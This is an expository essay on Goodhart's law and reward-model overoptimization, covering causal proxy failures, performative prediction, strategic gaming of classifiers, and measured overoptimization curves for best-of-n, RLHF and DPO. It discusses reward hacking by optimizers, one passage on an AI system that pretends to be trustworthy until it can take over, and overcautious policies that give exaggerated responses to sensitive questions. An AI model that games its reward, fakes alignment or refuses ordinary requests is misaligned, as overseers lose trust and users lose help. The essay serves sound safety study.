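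Breaking the link in these ways leaves V at its baseline, minus any loss from the intervention itself. For V to fall further, raising the proxy must harm the goal directly or use up something the goal needs. Suppose keen employees work more overtime and also produce more, but each hour of overtime tires them. Let overtime be U = C + X and output be V = C − 0.2U + Y, where C is keenness. Among employees who choose their own hours, each extra hour goes with 0.3 more output on average. If the manager orders an extra hour, output falls by 0.2. A positive covariance between U and V guarantees that slightly stricter selection on U helps, but an intervention that raises U can still lower V.

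Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a model that learns from causally structured data ends up with a proxy misaligned with the true goal if it ignores that structure. They distinguish three structures: a confounding factor (a hidden common cause), a new one they call mirror confounding, and a cascading one adapted from earlier work. Misalignment alone doesn't determine how large the loss is. In the overtime example, if the direct effect were +0.2 instead of −0.2, each ordered hour would increase output, but by 0.2 instead of the 0.7 that the employees' own choices would suggest.

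Gao and colleagues describe how this could happen with reward models. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The researchers expect this to look like regressional failure in their experiments, wasting optimization rather than doing active harm. I think the example fits reinforcement learning better than best-of-n sampling. A model in training can learn to pad its answers, but if the starting model's longer answers are more informative, picking the longest of n still improves quality somewhat.

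### Rewarding a cause of the goal

Even when a proxy causes the goal, the goal still has to follow from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with an instrumental goal, a state that is valuable only because it leads to the real goal. The agent receives a large reward M for reaching the real goal, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward matches the true reward, except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal.

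If a full round trip takes 100 steps, pursuing the real goal earns about M/100 per step, where M is the top reward. Staying at the instrumental goal earns M/20 per step, so the agent never goes on to the real goal. An error of 5% of M is enough to lose all the value, because the agent can collect the mistaken reward at every step.

Acting on a cause can also weaken it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention windmills, which slow the wind that made a site attractive. If a single windmill produces 100 units of power, and each additional one reduces the output of every windmill on the site by one unit, then ten windmills produce 910 units and fifty produce 2,550. A hundred produce only 100, though a planner relying on the original, accurate wind measurement would have expected 10,000.

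### Omitted attributes and shared resources

Harm becomes much more likely when the proxy and the rest of what people want draw on the same limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes, such as a feed's ad revenue and its users' well-being. More of each attribute is better, but each uses up part of a shared budget. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and an optimizer keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the budget allows.

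They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could still raise the proxy by reducing that attribute slightly and moving the freed resources to a counted one.

This result doesn't establish how bad the final state is. Suppose we have 10 units to split between two attributes, the proxy counts only the first, and we start with 2 units in each. The optimizer first puts the 6 unused units into the first attribute, which does no harm. After that, it can raise the first attribute only by taking units from the second.

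| First attribute | Second attribute | Value if V is the sum of square roots | Value if V is the sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | no lower limit |

An even split of 5 and 5 would be best under both definitions of value, giving 4.47 with square roots and 3.22 with logarithms. With square roots, neglecting the second attribute completely lowers V by more than a quarter from that best value but still leaves it above its starting value. With logarithms, V falls below its starting value once the second attribute drops under about 0.42, and it keeps falling without limit as the attribute approaches zero.

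The outcome also depends on the starting point. With square roots, full neglect beats the status quo only if the status quo has less than 2.5 units in each attribute. If each attribute starts at 4 units, optimizing the proxy lowers the value from 4.00 to 3.16. Optimizing a flawed proxy does the most good when many resources are unused.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition for unlimited loss. For every level u, the feasible worlds with V of at least u must form a closed and bounded set, so that changing the world far enough in any direction either is impossible or pushes V below u. Optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves out an attribute then eventually drives V below any such u, provided that attribute can fall far enough.

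For any number u, one of the feasible worlds with a value of at least u has the highest proxy score. From there, the optimizer can still raise the proxy by reducing an omitted attribute a little further. The new world has a higher proxy score than any world with a value of at least u, so its value must be below u. Because this holds for every u, there is no limit to how much value can be lost.

The condition fails if the attributes trade off at a constant rate. If V is simply the sum of two attributes that share 10 units, moving units from one to the other always leaves V at 10, even if the second attribute goes far below zero. Harm requires the trade to get worse as it continues. A sufficient condition in the paper is that the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, as with both square roots and logarithms. (The paper also assumes that values and costs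 add up across attributes and that no attribute becomes almost free.)

The paper's example is a content feed whose true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The total rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. In the paper, rewarding any pair of attributes eventually produces a net loss. But the loss is small here because the square of a negative value also counts toward the limit of 100, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would leave less for revenue and engagement.

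The model also assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others, which is often false. A factory that counts only output still has a reason to keep its workers healthy, because sick workers produce less. Optimizing the proxy therefore gives some protection to omitted attributes that help produce the counted ones, but only up to the point where more of them would no longer raise the proxy.

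### Why employers sometimes pay a flat salary

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked why many employers pay fixed wages even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. They argued that a contract also affects how workers divide their effort between tasks. A bonus for one task draws effort away from others that are hard to measure, so the employer may do better with no strong incentives (VoxEU, *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*).

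Suppose the 10 units are an employee's effort and V is the sum of the square roots of the effort on each of two tasks. A bonus for the first task alone leads the employee to put all 10 units into it, so V is 3.16. On a fixed salary, the employee puts in only the effort they would make anyway, say e units on each task, so V is 2√e. The salary is better if e is more than 2.5, the same threshold as before. Strong optimization of a partial measure therefore helps when people would otherwise do very little, and does harm when they would already do a reasonable job.

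Teaching is the standard example. In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, Holmström said that teachers whose pay depends mainly on test scores might spend too little time on skills such as creativity. VoxEU describes another option, splitting the job. One teacher teaches only mathematics and gets a bonus for mathematics scores, while another gets a salary and teaches the subjects that are hard to measure. The bonus can then be strong because the first teacher has no other task to neglect.

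*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI to designing a contract, since both require turning intended goals into something that can be implemented, and both leave things out. But the salary works because employees have some motivation of their own to do the unmeasured task, and an optimizer that pursues only the proxy has none.

### Predictions that change what they predict

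A prediction can also change the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the data the model is meant to predict. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error when each model is tested on the data that result from its own use. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. A developer who keeps retraining on fresh data can only settle on a stable model, which may not be the optimal one.

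Their coin example shows the difference. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.25θ, and the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ. (In the full example, half the coins lean towards tails by the same amount.) If predictions had no effect, θ = 0.2 would be right. But once that model is in use, the coin lands heads 75% of the time, so retraining raises θ to 0.25. Further retraining raises it until it settles at about 0.267, where the coin lands heads 76.7% of the time, as the model predicts.

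The optimal θ is 0.4. This model predicts a 90% chance of heads for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, yet its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the two solutions using a sensitivity condition. The data are ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by a distance d changes the data distribution by at most εd. They measure this change by the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. If the loss is also strongly convex (it curves upward by at least an amount γ around its minimum) and changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, then

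distance between stable and optimal parameters ≤ 2Lε/γ.

The gap is therefore small when feedback is weak. The guarantee that retraining converges to a stable model also requires ε < γ/β, where β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining then leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the previous distance to the stable model.

Without such a condition, retraining can produce the largest possible error every time. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction. Always predicting one half would cut the squared error from 1 to 0.25.

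Real decisions often resemble this example. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the data commonly change abruptly when decision-makers act on whether a prediction passes a threshold. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) argues that no major application justifies measuring sensitivity by the distance between model parameters, since people usually respond to decisions based on the predictions. Strong feedback also limits methods that predict a range meant to contain the true outcome a stated share of the time. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) proves that this share cannot be guaranteed once a related measure of sensitivity reaches 1.

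These bounds concern the model's accuracy, which is itself a proxy. Suppose the bank charges a higher rate to anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 15%, and a group of borrowers defaults 10% of the time at the ordinary rate and 20% of the time at the higher one. A model that predicts 10% for this group will be correct because the borrowers get the ordinary rate, and a model that predicts 20% will also be correct because they get the higher one. Both models are stable, and retraining can't reveal that the second one causes half of the defaults it predicts.

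### What limits the cost of acting on a proxy

In the two-attribute example, optimization can't lower the true value by more than the neglected attribute contributed at the start. With square roots, that limit is 1.41, because an attribute at zero contributes zero. The gain in the counted attribute offsets some of the loss. The same limit holds whenever the true value is a sum, the proxy ranks the counted part correctly, and every omitted attribute has a worst level with a finite value.

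One of the two improvements Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value, as long as the proxy values the counted attributes correctly. In the example, the optimizer would stop at 8 and 2, for a true value of √8 + √2 ≈ 4.24. But someone has to identify the omitted attributes well enough to protect them, which is hard when the proxy omits them because nobody listed them.

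The other method is to update the proxy as the world changes, so that it rewards whichever attributes currently yield the most value per unit of resource. At 8 and 2, the human would switch the proxy to the second attribute. This guarantees improvement only if the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with how often the human can intervene. If it can be wasteful, it could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately. Combining both methods leads to the best feasible state, which here is 5 and 5.

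Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, doubts that limiting an AI system's impact will prevent causal mistakes, because the system would estimate its impact with the same faulty causal model that produced the mistake. His example is someone who removes birds because they eat crops, without realizing that the birds also eat other pests. The damage may appear only after a long delay, when it is too late to correct the proxy. He also expects such mistakes to show up more in deployment than in testing, because testers usually restrict a system to actions whose effects they understand. A reader replied that a well-designed system could recognize the risk and act cautiously where it doesn't understand the causes. Manheim agreed that this might work but was unsure.

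Experiments help when the effect shows up quickly and doesn't depend on scale. Turning the needle on one barometer is enough to show that this doesn't change the weather, and ordering overtime for a random half of the staff would reveal the loss in output. However, a trial with one windmill would measure 100 units without showing what happens with a hundred windmills.

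## What happens when someone is searching for the proxy's errors?

When the coach's spreadsheet adds phone numbers to randomly chosen players' scores, the top scorers are average players as a group. Now suppose one player in ten learns how to trigger this error, and only those who are below average use it. The players who use it make up 5% of all players, so a coach who keeps the top 5% of scores keeps only them. Their average ability is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, which is worse than the coach would get by choosing players at random.

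The harm from an accidental error depends on how common the error is. Best-of-1,000 sampling has about a one in a thousand chance of drawing a one-in-a-million error, but someone who knows the error can produce it every time. The harm then depends on the worst outcome that this person can reach and that scores well enough to be chosen. Guarantees based on a proxy's average error or its correlation with the goal no longer help. The guarantee for proxies that are accurate on every outcome still holds, no matter who supplies the options.

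### Agents with their own aims, and agents paid to game

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures by the source of the agent's motive. In "adversarial misalignment", the agent already has its own goal and acts knowing which metric the regulator will use. In a "cobra effect", the regulator creates the motive by rewarding the metric.

In their model of the first kind, an agent exploits a metric without changing any score. Suppose a consultant supplies a city with plans, and the city scores each plan by its quality plus its polish, which are independent and vary equally. Half the plans use the consultant's own software. The consultant discards polished plans without the software and unpolished plans with it. Half of the remaining plans still use the software, but among the top 1% by score, 99.5% do. The filter doesn't change the average quality of those top plans, so the only damage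 to the city is whatever harm the software does.

Cobra effects are named after a story about colonial India that Manheim and Garrabrant describe as only supposedly historical. In the story, British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

The Colombian government scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who could receive social benefits. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. After local officials learned the formula, around 1997, far fewer families scored just above 47 than just below it. Household surveys, in which nobody gained from a low score, showed no such drop at the cutoff.

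Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, which suggests that people usually falsified the answers rather than the scores. In some municipalities, unusually many families gave nearly identical answers in the same month, and 97% of those families scored below 47. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were closer. It was somewhat smaller where there were more community organizations and newspaper readers, though Camacho and Conover call this evidence suggestive. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

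The proxy can also select an adversary. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of an AI system that behaves well until it has enough power to take over. The true goal is that the system always does what people want, and the proxy is that it does so during training. Suppose that, of 100 candidate systems, 10 are trustworthy, 1 is only pretending to be, and 89 visibly misbehave. Testing removes the 89, which is a large improvement, but 1 of the remaining 11 is still dangerous. More tests of the same kind won't lower that share, because the dangerous system passes them too.

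### When gaming has a price

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues study how well a designer can do when the formula is public. They doubt that keeping it secret is a reliable defense, since formulas leak and people can often work them out from past decisions.

In this model, the designer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person sees the rule and can change their measured features at a cost. The designer wants to classify people correctly according to their original features. A person changes their features only if this turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth, which limits how much anyone will change them.

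For example, suppose applicants' true scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and anyone with at least 50 is qualified. A place is worth $1,000 and each fake point costs $100, so nobody fakes more than 10 points.

| Published cutoff | True score needed to pass | Wrong decisions | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 40 | 34% | $0 |
| 55 | about 45 | 19% | $98 |
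| 60 | about 50 | none | $369 |

The designer does best by raising the cutoff by exactly the amount people can fake. Hardt and colleagues prove that a cutoff shifted this way is close to optimal for what they call separable costs. With these costs, each set of features is assigned a number, and the cost of changing from one set to another is the increase in that number, or zero if it doesn't increase.

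This accuracy burdens qualified applicants, who now have to fake points as well. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove that this happens whenever it takes more effort or money to look more qualified and none to look less so. The most accurate cutoff is never below the one that ignores gaming, and any gain in accuracy over the cutoff that ignores gaming raises the expected burden on qualified people. They argue that institutions should often choose a cutoff between the two. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

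The shifted cutoff works because faking is equally hard for everyone. If half the applicants could fake 10 points and the other half none, every cutoff would get at least 17% of decisions wrong. A cutoff of 50 admits unqualified fakers, and a cutoff of 60 rejects qualified people who can't fake. If everyone could fake any score without effort, the score would carry no information, and selecting on it would do no better than the baseline.

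Costs are also rarely separable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the assumption unrealistic because it implies that, for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other must be free in at least one direction. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless a widely believed conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding even a locally best rule is as hard as a large class of search problems with no known fast solution. These are worst-case results, though. In the experiments of *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a method that handles a broad class of costs came close to the accuracy achievable without gaming.

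Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. The method beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and a partly wrong estimate of how hard gaming is, but the gaming was simulated.

*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) describes a field experiment in Kenya. An app recorded how people used their phones and paid them if it classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, to measure how hard each one was to change. Outgoing texts were easy to fake and incoming calls much harder. The researchers then trained some rules to allow for these differences. Telling participants how the rules worked cut the accuracy of ordinary rules by 17% on average, and that of the adjusted rules by only 6%. The 2020 version of the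 study reported 23% and 8%.

This is a reduced gain, and a fairly small one. But the payments were also small, around $5 a week, and people would presumably do more to fool a rule if more money were at stake.

### Gaming or real improvement

Some people respond to a rule by improving at what it is meant to measure, while others game it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses cause and effect to distinguish the two responses. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true outcome, while improvement changes both. Suppose a software company favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. If good engineers simply tend to contribute more, extra contributions only make applicants look better.

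A proxy can still encourage improvement without causing the goal. Coding-test scores are an effect of skill, but if practicing raises them with less effort than memorizing leaked answers, applicants will practice. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is, in general, at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which, because any general method for the first could also be used for the second.

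Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, study the choice between cheap cheating and more expensive but more effective improvement. They find that a company that expects both responses sets a stricter cutoff, which moves unqualified people from cheating to improvement. As a simplified example, suppose cheating costs $100 and adds 5 points, while studying costs $300, adds 15 points and really raises ability. A place is worth $1,000, and anyone with a true score of at least 50 is qualified. With a cutoff of 50, people with true scores of 45 to 49 cheat their way in. With a cutoff of 55, they have to study, and only people who start at 50 to 54, and so are already qualified, can get in by cheating. But people who start at 35 to 39, who would have studied to reach 50, no longer study because they can't reach 55.

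### Does blind optimization behave like an adversary?

Best-of-n sampling and gradient training (adjusting a model in small steps that raise its score) can find errors that an adversary would use, even though they have no aims, because they favor high scores whatever the cause. *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates this with a proxy and a goal that are correlated and normally distributed, except that no outcome can lie more than a fixed distance from the average. With enough draws, the highest-scoring one ends up at the edge of what is possible, where the correlation no longer matters.

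Suppose the correlation is 0.8, and U² + V² can't exceed 25.

| Number of draws | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 |
| No limit | 0 |

The search eventually loses everything it gained, but after a billion draws it is still far above the baseline. An opponent who wanted V to be low could do much more damage. If a score of 4 were enough to be accepted, the opponent could supply an outcome with U = 4 and V = −3. Random draws with U = 4 have an average V of about 2.6, and V = −3 would practically never appear among them. Sampling doesn't favor low V, and it reaches only outcomes that the starting policy already produces reasonably often.

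Training can move a model further from its starting policy than sampling can. Suppose a reward model adds a little to the score for each of 40 stock phrases, and each phrase initially appears, independently, in one in ten of a language model's answers. An answer with all 40 phrases has a probability of 10^−40, so sampling will almost certainly never produce one. But answers with one more phrase score slightly higher, so gradient training can make every phrase more common until most answers contain nearly all of them.

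A KL penalty limits this. Always including all 40 phrases would take 92 nats, and with a limit of 10 nats the best-scoring policy uses about 15 phrases per answer, up from 4. If the reward model gave a bonus only for all 40 together, training would be as unlikely as sampling to find the bonus, because answers with fewer phrases would provide no signal. A person who could inspect the reward model might still find it.

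Whether blind optimization acts like an adversary depends on whether small, rewarded steps lead to the error and how far the policy may move from its starting point. Deliberate attacks on scoring models, including searches for high-scoring sequences of tokens, are not limited in either way. They can show that a large error exists, but not that ordinary training would reach it. If an attack fails, there may still be a large error that a more capable searcher could find.

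## How does true quality move as a learned reward model is optimized harder?

Only measurement can settle whether sampling or training reaches a reward model's large errors in practice. Measuring this requires knowing the true value at many levels of optimization pressure, including some well past the point where a sensible developer would stop. Gao and colleagues did so with their gold reward model, and later studies have copied their design or fitted their formulas.

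### A large reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues worked in the setting of InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 language models to follow written instructions. In the main experiments, the starting policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been fine-tuned on human demonstrations. A reward model with 6 billion parameters from the same project supplied the gold reward. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher gold score as better. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two even smaller proxies that barely beat chance.

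They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold score to a variance of 1. The starting policy is a fine-tuned model that already follows instructions to some degree. A gold reward of 0.5 means that answers are on average half a standard deviation better than that model's.

For best-of-n sampling, one batch of scored answers gives the whole curve. Suppose we rank N answers to a question by proxy score, from 1 (worst) to N (best), and pick n of them at random. The answer ranked i is the best of those n with probability

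C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the winner's average gold reward. OpenAI explains that this is more efficient than running best-of-n many times, because it considers every possible subset at once.

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves in each update. They used no KL penalty in the main runs. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

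This pattern appears clearly only in averages over many questions. On a single question, the gold score jumps each time a new answer gets the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

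### The two fitted formulas

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d = √KL. The square root is natural because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy, while reward usually grows in proportion to the change. In the earlier model with independent normal noise, the true value would follow a straight line in d, so any bend in the measured curve departs from that model.

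Let R(d) be the average gold reward, which is zero at the baseline. The formulas that fit best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

with separate constants α and β for each method and proxy. For best-of-n, α is the slope at the start and β sets how fast the curve bends down. For reinforcement learning, α is the gold reward at exactly 1 nat.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, not by deriving them from a theory. They doubt that the reinforcement-learning formula holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), which adds a third constant, but the best values of γ were so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

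To find the peak, we set the slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/2β and R(d*) = α²/4β.

The gain at the peak is half of what the straight line αd would give. The curve crosses zero again at d = α/β, which is twice the distance to the peak and so four times the KL divergence. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but this is where the peak lies, not how high it is.)

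For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = βd*.

The curve crosses zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e times the distance to the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

If we measure distance and gain relative to the peak, α and β drop out, so each method's curve has the same shape for every proxy. With x = d/d*, the share of the peak gain is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

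| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain relative to the peak, best-of-n | Gain relative to the peak, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |
| 16 | −800% | −155% |

A developer who stops at half or twice the ideal KL divergence loses little of the possible gain in true quality. Missing by a factor of four matters more, and for best-of-n the direction matters too. Stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence loses a quarter of the gain, while going to four times the ideal loses all of it.

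The harm from over-optimizing also depends on how quickly each method increases KL divergence. Best-of-n increases it very slowly. If true quality peaks at n = 100, the formula implies that it returns to baseline at n of about 5 million. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If that continues, the gain in true quality disappears after about 2.7 times the number of steps needed to reach the peak.

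Predicting the peak from early measurements is harder for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because the KL divergence at the peak grows exponentially with α/β. If α is three times β, the peak is at about 55 nats, but underestimating β by 10% moves the predicted peak to about 106 nats. With best-of-n, the same error raises the predicted KL divergence at the peak by only 23%.

### Which parts of the curves Gao and colleagues measured

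Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they chose the formula using all the data, then checked that a fit to the low-KL part predicted the rest. This is a weaker test because the high-KL data had already influenced the choice of formula.

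For best-of-n, the return to baseline is mostly an extrapolation. The return comes at four times as many nats as the peak, and the experiment reached 10 nats, so it could include the return only for proxies that peak at 2.5 nats or less (n of about 32).

Both formulas also fall without limit, but true quality can't do so when the number of possible answers is finite. Gao and colleagues write that the β term leads to "an unbounded loss of utility" in the limit of optimization. That follows from the formula, but they did not measure it, and the experiments don't show how far quality falls before it levels off.

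A developer cannot tell from the proxy score that true quality is nearing its peak. Gao and colleagues report that the proxy score eventually grew roughly linearly with d for both methods, though they found no formula that fit it well. Their fits to the early part underestimated how high it would go.

The gold reward curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but its gold reward peaked higher.

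Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty acted like early stopping, since it kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point. This result could depend heavily on the training settings.

### Curves that people judged

Two years earlier, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured a similar rise and fall with human judges. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and hired labelers to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. To test the reward model, they trained a range of policies against an early version of it, using KL penalties of different strengths. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' preferences fell further short of the reward model's predictions,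 and eventually the two became anti-correlated.

Moderate optimization against the reward model still improved the summaries. In the main experiments, labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback over the original writers' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n sampling with ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated people. On summaries from models trained on human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the learned reward models still agreed 62% of the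 time.

OpenAI later wrote that, in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. This is not a general threshold. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), policies typically moved up to 100 nats. The KL penalty subtracted at most 0.1 points of reward at that distance, and the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

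Bai and colleagues measured the gap between proxy and true quality in two ways. In the cheaper one, they split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against the first model and scored them with both. The scores agreed early in training but gradually diverged, with the second model scoring the policies lower. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this check can miss errors that both models share.

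In the other, crowdworkers compared versions of the policy saved at different points in training. Their choices can be checked against the reward model because its scores predict human choices. If answer A scores r points higher than answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which is 73% for one point and 88% for two. The crowdworkers found that the models improved significantly during training, but the ratings did not match these predictions. Bai and colleagues don't report a fall in overall helpfulness, so this counts as a reduced gain on the four-grade scale.

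They found that training could go too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the reward model's training data, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it. Crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful of two replies, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but little about what a very good reply looks like. A single curve for overall quality would have averaged the two aims.

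### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on human comparisons. They raise the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other one. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). These methods still contain a proxy. The KL-penalized optimum described earlier multiplies each starting probability by e^(U/β), so we can work backwards from a trained policy to the score that it implicitly maximizes:

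U = β · log(new probability/starting probability), plus a constant.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same kind of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human ones, and the models' win rate generally rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With looser limits on KL divergence, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

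Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits their data well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula's shape, fits about equally well. The reinforcement-learning formula predicts a return to baseline at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, and the best-of-n formula predicts it at 4 times. Data that fit both formulas therefore can't show which one correctly describes the decline after the peak.

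The implicit reward's accuracy in predicting human preferences was also a poor indicator of the resulting model's quality. The two had little or no correlation with DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but it disappeared among models of the same size.

The paper's explanation is that the comparisons do not constrain the policy where there are no data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the only data are two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. If the first two answers were equally likely to begin with, DPO requires only that they stay equally likely. A policy that gives each of them probability 0.5 satisfies this, and so does one that gives both the same tiny probability and nearly always produces the third, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated environment, Rafailov and colleagues found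 that all three methods put substantial probability on some sequences that never appeared in the data.

### Is a single peak inevitable?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ask what shapes the curve can take when the optimizer only selects among sampled answers. As before, let u be the share of possible answers that a given answer beats on proxy score, so that the winner of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). If r(u) is the average true value of answers at position u, the winner's average true value is

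f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

The effect of a second draw depends on the whole ranking. f(2) − f(1) is exactly twice the covariance of u and r(u), so the second draw helps if the proxy's ranking correlates positively with true value. When n is large, only the top of the ranking matters, because the winner's average position is n/(n + 1). Best-of-n then improves with n if r(u) is rising towards u = 1 and gets worse if it is falling.

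Khalaf and colleagues claim that for any bounded true reward, f always rises, always falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They match these four shapes to the slope of r(u) at the bottom and top of the ranking.

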